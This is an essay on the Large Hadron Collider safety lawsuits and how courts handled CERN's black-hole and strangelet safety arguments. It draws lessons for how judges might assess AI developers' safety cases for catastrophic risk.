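# Can judges assess a safety case for a catastrophic risk? The Large Hadron Collider lawsuits and AI developers' safety reports

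## The collider lawsuits and the question they leave for AI

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a particle accelerator that drives beams of subatomic particles into each other so that physicists can study what comes out. It sits in a ring-shaped tunnel 27 kilometres around, about 100 metres under the French-Swiss border near Geneva. CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, runs it on behalf of its member states, which numbered 20 when the machine started up in September 2008. Its beams could in principle collide at seven times the energy of the next most powerful collider. Some people feared that collisions at that energy might destroy the Earth, and between 2008 and 2012 they asked courts in Europe and the United States to stop the machine or limit it to a lower power.

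They worried most about two possibilities. A collision might produce a microscopic black hole that survived and slowly swallowed the planet, though most physicists expected any such black hole to evaporate at once. Or a collision might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks (particles that ordinary atoms lack), which would convert surrounding matter into more of the same.

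CERN had already looked into both in safety reviews that reported in 2003 and 2008. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, five physicists in CERN's theory division, wrote the second, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, as the LHC Safety Assessment Group (LSAG). The LSAG report examined the hypothetical objects that critics had named and found no risk in any of them, mainly because cosmic rays cause more energetic collisions all over the universe and the Earth is still here. Engineers call such a document a safety case: a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a given use. CERN's physicists did not use the term, but Cartlidge (2010) did in *Law and the end of the world*, an article for the magazine Physics World.

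A judge who received one of these lawsuits in 2008 therefore had a laboratory's report that there was no danger, a few critics who thought the report was wrong, and no way of checking the physics. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, a law review article on the litigation, explained why the usual ways of resolving a technical dispute would not help much. Judges who cannot follow such a dispute turn to experts, but here every possible expert had a stake in the outcome, either a career in physics or their own life. Nobody could inspect the physical evidence, since the decisive facts lay inside a black hole that did not yet exist. A mistake in either direction could also do serious harm, because a halt might suspend a huge scientific project over an unfounded fear, while a refusal to order one would lead to everyone's death if the critics were right.

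No court is on record as resolving the difficulty by testing the science. Judges received expert opinion almost entirely on paper, in CERN's reports and in expert declarations, which are sworn written statements that specialists make for one side in a lawsuit. As far as the published record shows, no judge used a court-appointed expert, a specialist chosen by the judge rather than by either party to report on a technical question. No court appears to have ruled on the physics after testing rival experts against each other. The closest any court came was a 2011 hearing in Cologne, where a critic and two scientists speaking for CERN argued in front of the judges.

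### The lawsuits

Opponents of colliders had gone to court before the LHC lawsuits. Walter Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, sued in California in 1999 and in New York in 2000 to stop the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider on Long Island, which Wagner thought might make strangelets. Both courts threw the cases out, as Cartlidge recounts, and the collider had made no strangelets a decade after it started up. Wagner then sued over the LHC, as did critics in Europe. The following sequence of events comes from the judgments, Johnson's survey of the litigation, and news reports such as Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine*.

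- 2008, Zurich. Gabriele Schröter, a German citizen living in Switzerland, sued CERN directly. The court dismissed the case.
- August 2008, Strasbourg. A group of critics, among them the German biochemist Otto Rössler, asked the European Court of Human Rights to block the start-up. The court refused, and left their complaint about the right to life for later.
- September 2008, Cologne. Schröter asked the administrative court for an emergency order obliging the German government to press for a limit on the collider's energy. The court refused, and the higher administrative court in Münster rejected the appeal that November.
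- September 2008, Honolulu. Wagner and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, sued CERN and the US agencies that had helped to pay for the collider. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), dismissed the case.
- February 2010, Karlsruhe. Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), declined to take up Schröter's complaint about the emergency rulings.
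- August 2010, Honolulu. The Ninth Circuit, in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), heard Wagner's appeal and upheld the dismissal. It is the federal appeals court for the western states.
- January 2011, Cologne. The administrative court rejected Schröter's claim in the main proceedings.
- October 2012, Münster. The higher administrative court rejected Schröter's claim on appeal.

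The German cases included both emergency and main proceedings. In emergency proceedings, a court quickly decides whether to order something while the main claim is pending, and in the main proceedings it decides the claim itself. The difference mattered because the collider's schedule did not depend on the courts. A faulty electrical connection put the collider out of service within weeks of its start-up, and it was not running when the Hawaii court ruled, as Scientific American's *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider* noted.

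CERN restarted the collider in November 2009. Three months later the Bundesverfassungsgericht accepted that it could not make Schröter wait for the main proceedings, because the accelerator would probably reach the energy she feared before they ended, and if she was right, her loss of rights would be final. It turned her down for other reasons. By the time the Münster court gave its last ruling, the collider had been running, with breaks, for almost three years, and CERN had announced a particle that looked like the Higgs boson. A court that rules so late can at least see that nothing has happened yet. That would not have satisfied a determined critic, since, as Johnson notes, a black hole might gain mass slowly, so switching the machine on could not prove it safe.

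### Expert evidence in the cases

The Hawaii court received its evidence in writing. The federal agencies filed four declarations with their request to dismiss the case, and Bruce Strauss of the Department of Energy attached the LSAG report to his. Wagner and Sancho replied with sworn statements of their own. Three physicists, Sheldon Glashow, Frank Wilczek and Richard Wilson, submitted a friend-of-the-court brief, a written argument from people who are not parties to the case. Judge Helen Gillmor held a hearing on the request to dismiss, but her order mentions no expert testifying there. The German emergency rulings were also based on documents, and the Bundesverfassungsgericht drew its summary of scientific opinion from the papers in the file.

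The main proceedings in Germany could change this picture, but the sources for them are thinner. *German Court Calls for Collider Safety Conference*, a press release from LHC Safety Review, a group that campaigned over the collider's risks, describes a three-hour hearing in Cologne at which Rössler debated two scientists representing CERN, Dr Voss and Dr Ringwald. So judges did hear rival specialists in person. The campaigners mention no court-appointed expert and no finding about which side was right about the physics. They say the court rejected the claim because the dangers were still only theoretical, and that Schröter's lawyer replied that CERN's safety reports also rested on mere theories.

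The same press release quotes the presiding judge, Hans-Martin Niemeier, as saying that it "should be possible to discuss" the safety questions at a conference, but its headline describes this as a call for one. *Rossler-Cook versus Hawking and the CERN Detectors*, a critic's post on the futurist website Lifeboat Foundation, goes further and says the court asked "CERN and the world" for a conference. The post dates the episode to 27 January 2011. Niemeier's own words are milder than either version and do not commit anyone to anything.

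The Münster court came closest to endorsing the physics. According to AFP's *German woman fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2012), it found "no evidence to doubt the correctness of these safety reports" and added that nobody had presented conclusive evidence against them. This finding firmly favours CERN, but it is also about what the claimant had failed to show. AFP mentions neither a court-appointed expert nor any examination of rival experts.

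The claim that no court appointed an expert is therefore better supported for some cases than for others. The American rulings and the 2010 constitutional decision are public documents, and none of them mentions such an appointment. For the main proceedings of 2011 and 2012, the claim depends on a press release and short news stories, and the news stories might well have left out such a detail.

Courts could end these cases without an expert because the law let them decide on other grounds before reaching the science. In US federal courts a claimant needs standing. The Ninth Circuit applied the standard three-part test, which requires a real and personal injury or a credible threat of one, a causal connection between the injury and the conduct at issue, and a likelihood that a favourable ruling would remedy the injury. A claimant who fails any part of the test loses, whether or not the collider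 could create dangerous black holes. The Hawaii court had stopped even earlier, at the question of whether American involvement in the collider was large enough for US environmental law to apply.

German courts applied deference, which means that a court checks how a public body reached its decision but does not replace that decision with its own. The federal government had concluded that the collider was safe, and the judges asked whether it had reached that conclusion properly. Deference requires a closer look at the safety report than standing does, because the judges have to examine what the government relied on, but they still do not have to decide whether the physicists were right.

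### Why AI raises the question again

Johnson wrote the article partly to give judges methods they could use in later cases, and its list of technologies that might lead to such cases includes artificially intelligent machines, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. A case about AI was speculative in 2009, but frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now write documents arguing that a particular model is safe enough to release or use internally. Some of the harms the developers consider would be catastrophic. If a dispute over one of these documents reaches a court, a judge with no training in machine learning will have to assess the argument.

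A lawsuit over AI risk would resemble the collider lawsuits much more in the judge's position than in the science. Like CERN, an AI developer writes the safety case for its own machine and has a large stake in the answer. The harm has not happened, so there is no accident to investigate. People who know enough to find a flaw in the safety case may well have a stake of their own. But an AI developer has no evidence as convenient as cosmic rays, a natural experiment that has been running for billions of years, so a court may find its safety case harder to assess than the LSAG report.

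Reactions to Johnson's article show how awkward the judge's task is. When Cartlidge asked John Ellis, the CERN theorist and LSAG author, about the article, Ellis could not see how a court could avoid asking whether the science is right. Johnson concedes that no non-physicist can evaluate CERN's argument thoroughly. If both are right, a court has to judge science that it cannot thoroughly evaluate. Don Lincoln, a particle physicist at Fermilab near Chicago, concluded that American courts were the wrong place for such disputes, because a trial between opposing sides can give undue weight to arguments that the science does not support. Johnson thought that courts that refused to get involved would be abandoning the rule of law.

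There are three main views on what a judge should do instead of attempting the physics alone. The first is that judges should leave the science to legislatures and government agencies, and at most check that those bodies did their work. The second, Johnson's, is that judges should examine the assessors: how settled their theory is, how carefully they worked, and what they stood to gain from the answer. The third is that a judge should appoint a neutral expert to review the safety case and report to the court on whether its argument holds.

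## How CERN argued that black holes and strangelets were no danger

CERN's main argument was that the Earth has survived cosmic rays, which are fast protons and atomic nuclei from space, even though some of them collide with it at higher energies than the LHC can produce. A judge can follow this without knowing any physics. But this simple version doesn't cover the important case of a black hole moving slowly enough to stay inside the Earth. To address that case, the physicists needed astronomy and several assumptions about gravity.

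### Counting natural collisions

Physicists measure a particle's energy in electronvolts (eV), and a TeV is a trillion of them. At the LHC's design energy each proton carries 7 TeV and meets another like it head-on, so the full 14 TeV can go into making new particles. A cosmic ray that hits a proton at rest spends most of its energy on carrying the debris forward, so it needs far more than 14 TeV to do the same job. The formula is short:

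cosmic-ray energy = (collision energy)² ÷ (2 × rest energy of a proton)

A proton's rest energy, the energy equivalent of its mass, is about 0.94 × 10⁹ eV. Squaring 14 TeV gives 1.96 × 10²⁶ eV², and dividing that by twice the rest energy, 1.88 × 10⁹ eV, gives roughly 10¹⁷ eV. This is about 15,000 times the energy of a single LHC proton. Astronomers have recorded cosmic rays of around 10²⁰ eV.

Ellis and colleagues then estimated how many comparable collisions cosmic rays had already caused. Cosmic rays of at least 10¹⁷ eV hit each square centimetre of the Earth about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ times a second. Over the Earth's whole surface and its 4.5 billion years, that comes to more than 3 × 10²² hits. The LHC was expected to produce about 10¹⁷ proton collisions in each of its two main detectors over their working lives, so the Earth has already undergone the equivalent of about a hundred thousand LHC programmes.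 The Sun, with 10,000 times the surface area, has undergone about a billion, and all the stars in the visible universe together about 10³¹.

These totals assume that each cosmic ray is a single proton. An iron nucleus divides its energy among 56 protons and neutrons, so if every high-energy cosmic ray were iron, the totals would fall by a factor of about 56. The Earth would still have undergone the equivalent of well over a thousand LHC programmes.

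The number of cosmic-ray collisions in nature is enough by itself to rule out one hypothetical danger. Some theorists have speculated that empty space could drop into a lower-energy state, starting from a small bubble that would expand and destroy everything in its path. Such a bubble would spread wherever it formed and however fast the particles around it were moving, so if the collider's collisions could start one, cosmic rays would have done so billions of years ago.

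### Black holes that might stay in the Earth

Black holes are harder to dismiss, because those made by cosmic rays would move much faster than those made at the LHC. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so whatever the collision makes keeps flying forward. A black hole made this way with a mass equivalent to 14 TeV would carry more than 7,000 times its rest energy. If it had no electric charge, it would cross the Earth in a fraction of a second and hit perhaps one particle on the way. At the LHC the two beams largely cancel each other's motion, so the products are slower. Most would still exceed the 11 kilometres per second needed to escape the Earth's gravity, but a few might not. The Earth's survival under cosmic rays is therefore weak evidence that a neutral black hole that settles inside it would be harmless. Ellis and colleagues acknowledged that speed was a "significant difference"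 between natural collisions and the collider's.

Giddings and Mangano set out to close the gap in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008). The LSAG, of which Mangano was a member, took its black-hole argument largely from this paper. The paper starts by assuming, in the critics' favour, that the LHC could make black holes. Under Einstein's theory of gravity it could not, because gravity between particles is far too weak. But some theories add extra dimensions of space, too small to notice, in which gravity becomes strong at very short distances. The LHC could make black holes only if one of these theories is right and the effect starts at energies the LHC can reach.

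Even then, a microscopic black hole should vanish at once. Stephen Hawking calculated in the 1970s that black holes radiate energy and shrink, and one made at the LHC should last about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. Nobody has detected this Hawking radiation, and Giddings and Mangano admit that parts of the original derivation rest on apparently invalid assumptions. They rely more on the general rule in quantum mechanics that an object decays unless some conserved quantity prevents it. A black hole made from two quarks, the particles inside protons, would have only the conserved quantities that the quarks had, so it should be able to decay back into ordinary particles.

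If that reasoning fails and the black hole is stable, it would still usually start with an electric charge, because quarks are charged, and matter slows charged objects in a well-understood way. The Earth would stop charged black holes of up to about 7 TeV, and the Sun would stop heavier ones. Cosmic rays would have left billions of them inside both bodies, with no visible effect. This argument requires the black hole to keep its charge. The known way for it to lose charge depends on quantum effects much like those behind Hawking radiation, so if the radiation doesn't occur, the discharge probably doesn't either. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which a black hole would be both stable and neutral.

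They nevertheless devoted most of their paper to what a stable, neutral black hole would do. It would start out smaller than an atomic nucleus and drift through the Earth, capturing any nucleus close enough for its pull to overcome the electrical forces holding that nucleus in place. Once its reach exceeded the size of an atom, matter would flow into it more like water down a drain.

How fast the black hole grows depends on the number of extra dimensions. Gravity is stronger than usual only up to a crossover distance, beyond which it behaves normally. With many extra dimensions, that distance is smaller than an atom, so the black hole soon pulls in matter only by ordinary gravity, which is weak for such a light object. With only one or two, the stronger pull can extend much further, and the black hole grows much faster.

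In the table, the times for the Earth are minimums and the times for a star are maximums, because Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in a star. The dimensions include time, so the everyday world has four.

| Dimensions | Growth time in the Earth, at least | Time to destroy a dense star, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 300,000 years in the worst case | a few thousand years (white dwarf) |
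| 6 | tens of thousands of years | a few thousand years (white dwarf) |
| 7 | 6 to 80 billion years | 80 million years (white dwarf) |
| 8 or more | about 100 billion years | 10 million years (neutron star) |

The Sun has about five billion years left, so with seven or more dimensions the Earth would reach its natural end before a black hole could consume it. With five or six dimensions, the black hole might consume the Earth first, so the argument relies on evidence from stars.

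A white dwarf is the remnant of a burnt-out star, with roughly the mass of the Sun packed into the volume of the Earth. It is therefore dense enough to stop even a fast, neutral black hole. Giddings and Mangano calculated that in the cases that mattered for the Earth, cosmic rays would leave more than 5,000 black holes trapped in a suitable white dwarf within ten million years, even if all the cosmic rays were iron. The black holes would then consume the star from inside. Yet the paper names eight suitable white dwarfs that have survived for between about 100 million and 2.5 billion years. All have about the Sun's mass or more, and magnetic fields too weak to drain incoming cosmic rays of their energy.

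Together, the arguments from the Earth and from white dwarfs cover every possible crossover distance. A black hole would grow too slowly in the Earth to do harm if the crossover distance is below about 200 ångströms (an ångström is roughly the width of an atom), and white dwarfs rule out stable black holes if it is above about 15 ångströms. Where both arguments apply, Giddings and Mangano found that a black hole would need about 19,000 times longer to grow in the Earth than in a white dwarf. By that ratio, if a white dwarf has lasted 100 million years, the Earth would last nearly two trillion.

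Neutron stars, which are denser still, provide a further but less certain check. Their magnetic fields keep out most high-energy cosmic rays, so Giddings and Mangano looked at pairs in which a neutron star orbits an ordinary star. Cosmic rays could make neutral black holes in the ordinary star, and these could fly into the neutron star unhindered by its magnetic field. This check is weaker if cosmic rays are mostly heavy nuclei. But with eight or more dimensions, black holes would grow so slowly in the Earth that the safety argument does not depend on neutron stars.

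*Probing the Improbable* (2008), a paper on how to assess very unlikely disasters, cites CERN's case on black holes as a good example of limiting a risk through several separate arguments. A critic has to refute the argument from evaporation, then the one from charge, then the one from growth rates or the one from stars. Koch, Bleicher and Stöcker (2008) reached the same conclusion as CERN in *Exclusion of black hole disaster scenarios at the LHC*.

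### How the reasons changed

A judge reading the file in 2008 would also have noticed that physicists had earlier given a different argument. Johnson (2017) describes the sequence of arguments in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, a book chapter that follows up the 2009 law review article.

In 1999, during the scare over the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at the Brookhaven laboratory, physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future would have enough energy to make a black hole. The safety review that Brookhaven commissioned shows why they were so sure. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues estimated that gravity in a RHIC collision would be about 10⁻²² times as strong as the nuclear force, and called the figures relevant to black holes "absurdly small".

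In 2001 two teams of theorists showed that the LHC, by then under construction, might make black holes after all. *High Energy Colliders as Black Hole Factories*, one of their papers, concluded that the LHC would make black holes in large numbers if extra dimensions made gravity strong at energies of around a TeV. The 1999 physicists had made no arithmetical mistake, but they had assumed ordinary gravity. Other theorists had already published the alternative in 1998.

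The panel that reported in 2003 concluded that black holes would be harmless because they would evaporate through Hawking radiation. In 2004 William Unruh, a pioneer of the theory of black-hole evaporation, questioned whether that radiation was certain. By 2007 the collider was nearing completion and the press and the public were asking about safety. CERN accepted that it needed to look again and set up the LSAG. According to Johnson's earlier article, Giddings took up the problem because the "Black Hole Factories" paper had provoked so many questions.

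Johnson thinks this pattern, in which the conclusion stays the same while the reasons for it change, could be a sign that the research began from the answer. That may be right, but the account goes too far in saying that CERN stopped relying on Hawking radiation. The LSAG report still gives evaporation as the first reason not to worry, though as of 2008 the argument no longer depends on it. Unruh's doubts were also narrower than they may sound. Giddings and Mangano quote a later talk in which he called the effect "almost certainly right" despite its "shaky derivation".

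In 2003 the case for safety had depended on a theory that nobody had tested. The 2008 argument was stronger than its predecessors because Giddings and Mangano asked what would follow if the theory were false, and checked the answer against stars that astronomers can observe. The failure of the 1999 assurance is still awkward for CERN's side, because the failure came from an assumption that few people at the time would have thought to question.

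### A black hole that evaporates slowly

Rainer Plaga, an astrophysicist in Bonn, thought the new argument had a similar weakness. In *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes*, Plaga (2008) argued that Giddings and Mangano had considered only black holes that evaporate at once and black holes that never evaporate, and had left out any that evaporate more slowly. Plaga did not dispute any of their calculations.

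Plaga took the missing case from a model by the physicists Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms, in which a very small black hole radiates only weakly but radiates more strongly as it gains mass. In Plaga's example, a black hole trapped in the Earth grows to about a kilogram within a few milliseconds. Its radiation then limits how much matter falls in, and its mass stops changing. It keeps turning about 17,000 tonnes of rock a year into radiation, releasing the energy of a 12-megaton bomb every second. Near the surface it would look like a nuclear explosion beside the collider, and deep in the Earth it would eventually cause catastrophic heating and earthquakes.

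The same object would have little effect on a white dwarf. Its energy output would be about one ten-thousandth of the heat the star already loses, and it would need far longer than the age of the universe to consume the star. The survival of old white dwarfs would then provide no evidence about the danger to the Earth. This challenges a central assumption of CERN's argument, that whatever could ruin a planet would also ruin a dense star.

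Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes*, replied within the month that the example contradicted itself. The power a black hole radiates depends on its size, and smaller ones are hotter. For a black hole as wide as the one in Plaga's example, the standard formula gives about a tenth of a microwatt, which is 10²³ times less than Plaga's figure. They traced the discrepancy to a formula that treats the black hole as if it were in ordinary four-dimensional space, where an object of that mass would be far smaller and therefore far hotter. This error made the radiation much stronger, although the model was supposed to weaken it. They added that even without the error, radiation would not hold back a black hole's growth in a white dwarf in the way the scenario requires, so the limits from those stars would still apply.

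Plaga answered in a revised version that the formula came directly from Casadio and Harms, and that Giddings and Mangano were simply insisting on the standard theory. This does not explain why a black hole with suppressed radiation should outshine a normal one by a factor of 10²³, and Giddings and Mangano's reply looks much stronger on this point.

Casadio, Fabi and Harms (2009), who had created the model, then calculated in *Possibility of Catastrophic Black Hole Growth in the Warped Brane-World Scenario* how such black holes would grow and decay, and argued that the black holes would not cause a catastrophe. Plaga accepted the calculation but objected that it covered values of one free parameter, a critical mass, only up to 10,000 kilograms. He found runaway growth above about 13,000 kilograms. Values that high would require the extra dimension to be curved on a scale of more than about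 15 micrometres, and experiments at the time had ruled out only scales above 44 micrometres. Casadio and Harms had called such values physically unreasonable, but Plaga saw no grounds for excluding them.

Plaga had a second objection, which the published reply did not address. The proof that white dwarfs stop black holes uses an approximation that works only when the black hole is at least about three times heavier than the scale at which gravity becomes strong. Lighter black holes might also form, and nobody can reliably predict how they would behave. If they interacted with matter much less than expected, they could pass through a white dwarf as they would pass through the Earth. This is a real limit of the calculation, but it is not evidence that such black holes exist, are stable and lose their charge.

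The paper ended by suggesting practical precautions rather than a ban. CERN could raise the collision energy by a factor of about two at a time, examine more than the planned one in ten million collisions, and set the detectors to flag a possible black hole so that operators could stop the machine. A judge might find these precautions easier to weigh than the physics, because the judge could consider how burdensome each one would be without deciding whether a particular theory of gravity is true.

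### Strangelets

The strangelet argument has a different history and depends much more on laboratory data. It began in 1999, when the Sunday Times reported fears that RHIC could destroy the Earth. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008), a history of such scares, recounts that Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, had appointed a committee to investigate them, and its members wrote the review by Jaffe and colleagues. RHIC collides heavy ions, which are large atomic nuclei such as those of gold, and the LHC collides lead nuclei for part of its running time.

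Jaffe and colleagues found that a strangelet could be dangerous only if four things were true. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk. Lumps small enough to come out of a collision would have to last a reasonable time. The stable form would have to be negatively charged, because ordinary nuclei are positive and would repel a positive strangelet. And a heavy-ion collision would have to be able to make a strangelet. The committee thought each of these unlikely and knew of no plausible way for a collision to make one.

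They also used a version of the cosmic-ray argument. The Moon has no atmosphere, so iron nuclei from space strike iron in its surface directly. About 10²⁸ such collisions have occurred at energies comparable to those of an older Brookhaven machine, and the Moon has not turned into strange matter. Other physicists had made a similar argument about collisions in interstellar space. A dangerous strangelet produced there would have drifted into a forming star and blown it up.

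Both arguments have loopholes. A strangelet made on the Moon might be moving so fast that it breaks up before it can settle. One made in space might decay before it reaches a star, yet live long enough to do harm on Earth. Kent (2000) examined such loopholes in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*. He noted that Jaffe and colleagues had changed their position considerably in the revised version of their Brookhaven paper, by admitting that unlucky strangelet properties could invalidate every limit inferred from nature. But Kent also said that the loopholes did not affect the theoretical case against strangelets, which Jaffe and colleagues had come to treat as the main one.

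By 2008 CERN could test part of the theory against results from RHIC. The 2003 CERN report had considered three ways a collision could make a strangelet. It might form directly from the hot matter of the collision, nearby particles might clump together afterwards, or a hot plasma might cool by shedding strange antiquarks until a lump rich in strange quarks remained. RHIC's measurements were strong evidence against the third, since the plasma flies apart within about 10⁻²³ seconds and has no time to cool in that way. The clumping model gives much the same numbers as direct formation, so Ellis and colleagues had essentially one calculation to do.

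That calculation treats the collision as a furnace. At RHIC, a model with a single temperature of about 1.6 trillion degrees correctly predicted the proportions of the different particles, including a rare one with three strange quarks. At that temperature, each extra proton or neutron makes a nucleus about 300 times less likely to form. For a nucleus of ten, this reduces the chance by a factor of about 3 × 10⁻²⁵. Ellis and colleagues estimated a chance of about 10⁻¹³ that the LHC's whole heavy-ion programme would make even one ordinary nucleus of that size in this way. A strangelet of the same size should be rarer still, because it also needs strange quarks and would melt at a small fraction of the furnace's temperature. The Brookhaven review had compared making a strangelet to making an ice cube in a furnace.

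A more powerful collider should be less likely to produce strangelets, because a strangelet needs a surplus of matter over antimatter, and the only source of that surplus is the two original nuclei. At higher energies their contents spread over a larger region, while the collision creates new matter and antimatter in nearly equal amounts, so the surplus becomes thinner. Comparisons of RHIC's data with results from older machines had already shown this. The temperature levels off as energy rises, so the difference in strangelet risk between RHIC and the LHC comes mainly from the thinner surplus.

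The direct searches for strangelets provide only limited evidence of safety. Experiments at Brookhaven and CERN had found none, and the most recent, at RHIC, limited the rate to less than one per million head-on gold collisions. But RHIC's planners expected about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions over the machine's lifetime, so that limit still allows for thousands of strangelets. The safety argument depends on the furnace model being right, so the model's success in predicting other particles is important.

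### What the collider's own results add

The LHC reached 8 TeV in its first run and 13 TeV in 2015. Its two largest detectors, ATLAS and CMS, have searched for the burst of particles that an evaporating black hole would produce and have found none. This is evidence against the extra-dimension theories on which the fear depends, at least the versions in which the LHC would make many black holes. It is weaker evidence against stable, neutral black holes, which would leave the detector without producing a burst.

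The Earth's survival since 2010 cannot rule out a slow-growing black hole, since even the fastest-growing dangerous one in Giddings and Mangano's calculations would take tens of thousands of years to destroy the planet. It is stronger evidence against Plaga's scenario, in which a trapped black hole would have had noticeable effects within milliseconds. But it rules that scenario out only if the collider has made a black hole slow enough to be trapped, and nobody knows whether it has.

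The collider provided a direct test of the strangelet argument. Ellis and colleagues had written that a thousand heavy-ion collisions would be enough for a first check of the furnace model at the new energies. ALICE, the detector built for those collisions, has since measured particle proportions that broadly fit the model, with almost no surplus of matter over antimatter, as predicted in the safety argument.

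These arguments don't automatically apply to a bigger machine. Physicists have proposed a 100 TeV collider, and by the same formula a cosmic ray would need about 5 × 10¹⁸ eV to match it. Cosmic rays quickly become rarer at higher energies, and those above that threshold are roughly 2,600 times rarer than those that match the LHC. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, therefore reworked the black-hole argument for the larger machine, recalculating how many black holes would be trapped in the Earth and what effects they would have on white dwarfs and neutron stars. They ruled out stable charged black holes, but for neutral ones they again had to rely on evidence from those stars.

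## What the American courts did with the expert declarations

CERN's safety argument, the LSAG report, reached an American judge as Attachment 15 to a declaration by Bruce Strauss, a program manager at the US Department of Energy who had not written it. Neither CERN nor the physicists who wrote the report took part in the case. Wagner and Sancho had named CERN as a defendant and hired someone to deliver the court papers to its headquarters. When CERN did not answer, they asked the court in Honolulu to rule against it by default. The journalist Alan Boyle reported in *Eleventh hour legal wrangling* (2008) that the Swiss government then objected that only the US embassy could serve papers on CERN, through the Swiss foreign ministry.

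### What the two sides filed

Wagner and Sancho, who had no lawyer, filed their complaint on 21 March 2008. Three months later, the government asked Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii to dismiss the case or else decide it without a trial. The table lists the main evidence and what Gillmor did with it in her order.

| Document | Subject | What the judge did with it |
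|---|---|---|
| Declaration of Bruce Strauss, with the LSAG report attached | US money and influence at CERN, plus one numbered paragraph on safety | Relied on it for money and influence; reported the safety paragraph as the government's position |
| Declaration of Morris Pripstein, National Science Foundation | The foundation's contributions | Relied on it for money |
| Declaration of Joanna Livengood | Whether Fermilab is a separate legal body | Cited it on that point |
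| Declaration of Denis Kovar | Not described in the order | Listed it |
| Affidavits of Wagner and Sancho | The dangers, and replies to the government | Listed them |
| Second declaration of Strauss | Wagner's qualifications, funding and safety | Listed it, noting that he had no permission to file it |
| Brief of Glashow, Wilczek and Wilson | The safety questions, which they considered settled | Refused it, then considered it |

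One of Wagner's affidavits contains both a serious objection and a weak argument, which a judge would have had to tell apart. An unsigned copy, Wagner (2008), in *The Official Act against CERN*, objects to CERN's 2003 review on the grounds that the collider's black holes might be slow enough to stay in the Earth, a problem Giddings and Mangano later set out to address. A few paragraphs later, Wagner puts the chance of disaster at 50%. He reasons that the risk is more than zero and less than 100%, so the best estimate is halfway between, but this reasoning would give every uncertain event a 50% chance.

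Wagner's credentials would not have helped a judge tell the two arguments apart. The affidavit calls him a nuclear physicist, but his degrees were in law and in biological sciences, with a minor in physics. He summarized the dangers by pasting in part of a Wikipedia article, and he vouched for its anonymous author. A judge who dismissed the affidavit for these reasons would have rejected the good objection as well as the bad arithmetic.

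Wagner wanted the court to halt the collider until he and other scientists had reviewed the LSAG report, which CERN had not yet released. He said he would need at least six months to review it. He also referred to affidavits by Mark Leggett, on the ethics of how CERN had organised its review, and James Blodgett, on how CERN's reasons for calling black holes harmless had changed. Gillmor did not mention Leggett or Blodgett in the order.

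The government answered Wagner partly by attacking his expertise. In his second declaration, filed four days before the hearing, Strauss said that only someone competent in high-energy physics could judge whether the collider was safe, and that a background in "health physics or nuclear medicine" was not enough. According to Boyle's *Still fussing in the courts about the LHC* (2008), Strauss also questioned Wagner's account of his research career, and pointed out that outside experts had reviewed the LSAG report and experts at the American Physical Society had endorsed it. Wagner replied on the morning of the hearing, complaining of personal attacks. He then suggested that Strauss resented him for having found a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle that Strauss had once looked for without success.

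The three physicists who filed a brief were Glashow and Wilczek, both Nobel laureates, and Wilson, a Harvard specialist in nuclear safety and risk. They told the court that the safety questions "have been raised, studied and answered decisively". But according to Boyle, an early draft of the brief that ended up in the court file described the LHC as a linear accelerator, when it is a ring, and said it would not collide nuclei, which it does. Their lawyer said that Glashow had caught the mistakes himself and that the final version would correct them.

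Gillmor at first refused the brief for a different reason. Nothing attached to it proved that the three physicists had been involved, so she treated it as unsupported argument. They then sent affidavits, and on 26 September she accepted the brief, wrote that she had considered it, and dismissed the case. Her order does not discuss what the brief said about physics. All three physicists had already worked on questions about the Brookhaven collider, and Wilczek had co-written its safety review.

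Both sides also cited papers on black holes that had not yet appeared in a journal. The physicists cited the study by Koch and colleagues, which found no danger, and Wagner cited Plaga's, which found one. A judge who wanted to weigh the science would therefore have had the main positions in front of her, but nobody to question about them. A Justice Department spokesman told Boyle that at the hearing Gillmor had criticised both sides for their disjointed filings and wanted no more without her permission.

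### Why money and control decided the case

Wagner and Sancho relied on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires a federal agency to write an environmental impact statement before it takes any "major Federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". When the federal government only partly funds a project, judges first ask how much of the money is federal and how much control the government has. If the government provides little of the money and has little control, there is no major federal action, and the judges don't need to ask what the project might do.

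Because this question concerned the court's power to hear the case, Gillmor did not have to assume, as judges normally do at such an early stage, that the plaintiffs' claims were true. She could consider sworn statements, and Wagner and Sancho had to prove that the court had jurisdiction.

Strauss put the total US contribution at $531 million and the construction cost at $5.84 billion, which made the American share about 9%. In earlier cases, judges had found no major federal action where the federal share was 10%, 6% or 1.6%. Gillmor noted that other documents listed a cost far above $5 billion, but a higher total would have made the American share smaller. She left out money that the agencies had budgeted for running the collider, including $87 million from the National Science Foundation, because only funds already paid out counted.

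The evidence on control came from a 1997 agreement between the United States and CERN. American agencies were to help build 38 of about 1,890 superconducting magnets and two of the four detectors. The United States could send an observer to CERN's council but could not vote there, and it had no say in how CERN ran the collider. Wagner and Sancho disputed this at the hearing but offered no substantive written evidence.

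The government therefore won on Strauss's testimony, but the parts that mattered were financial and required no scientific expertise. Gillmor never had to decide whether Strauss's paragraph on safety was right, or whether he was suitable to write it.

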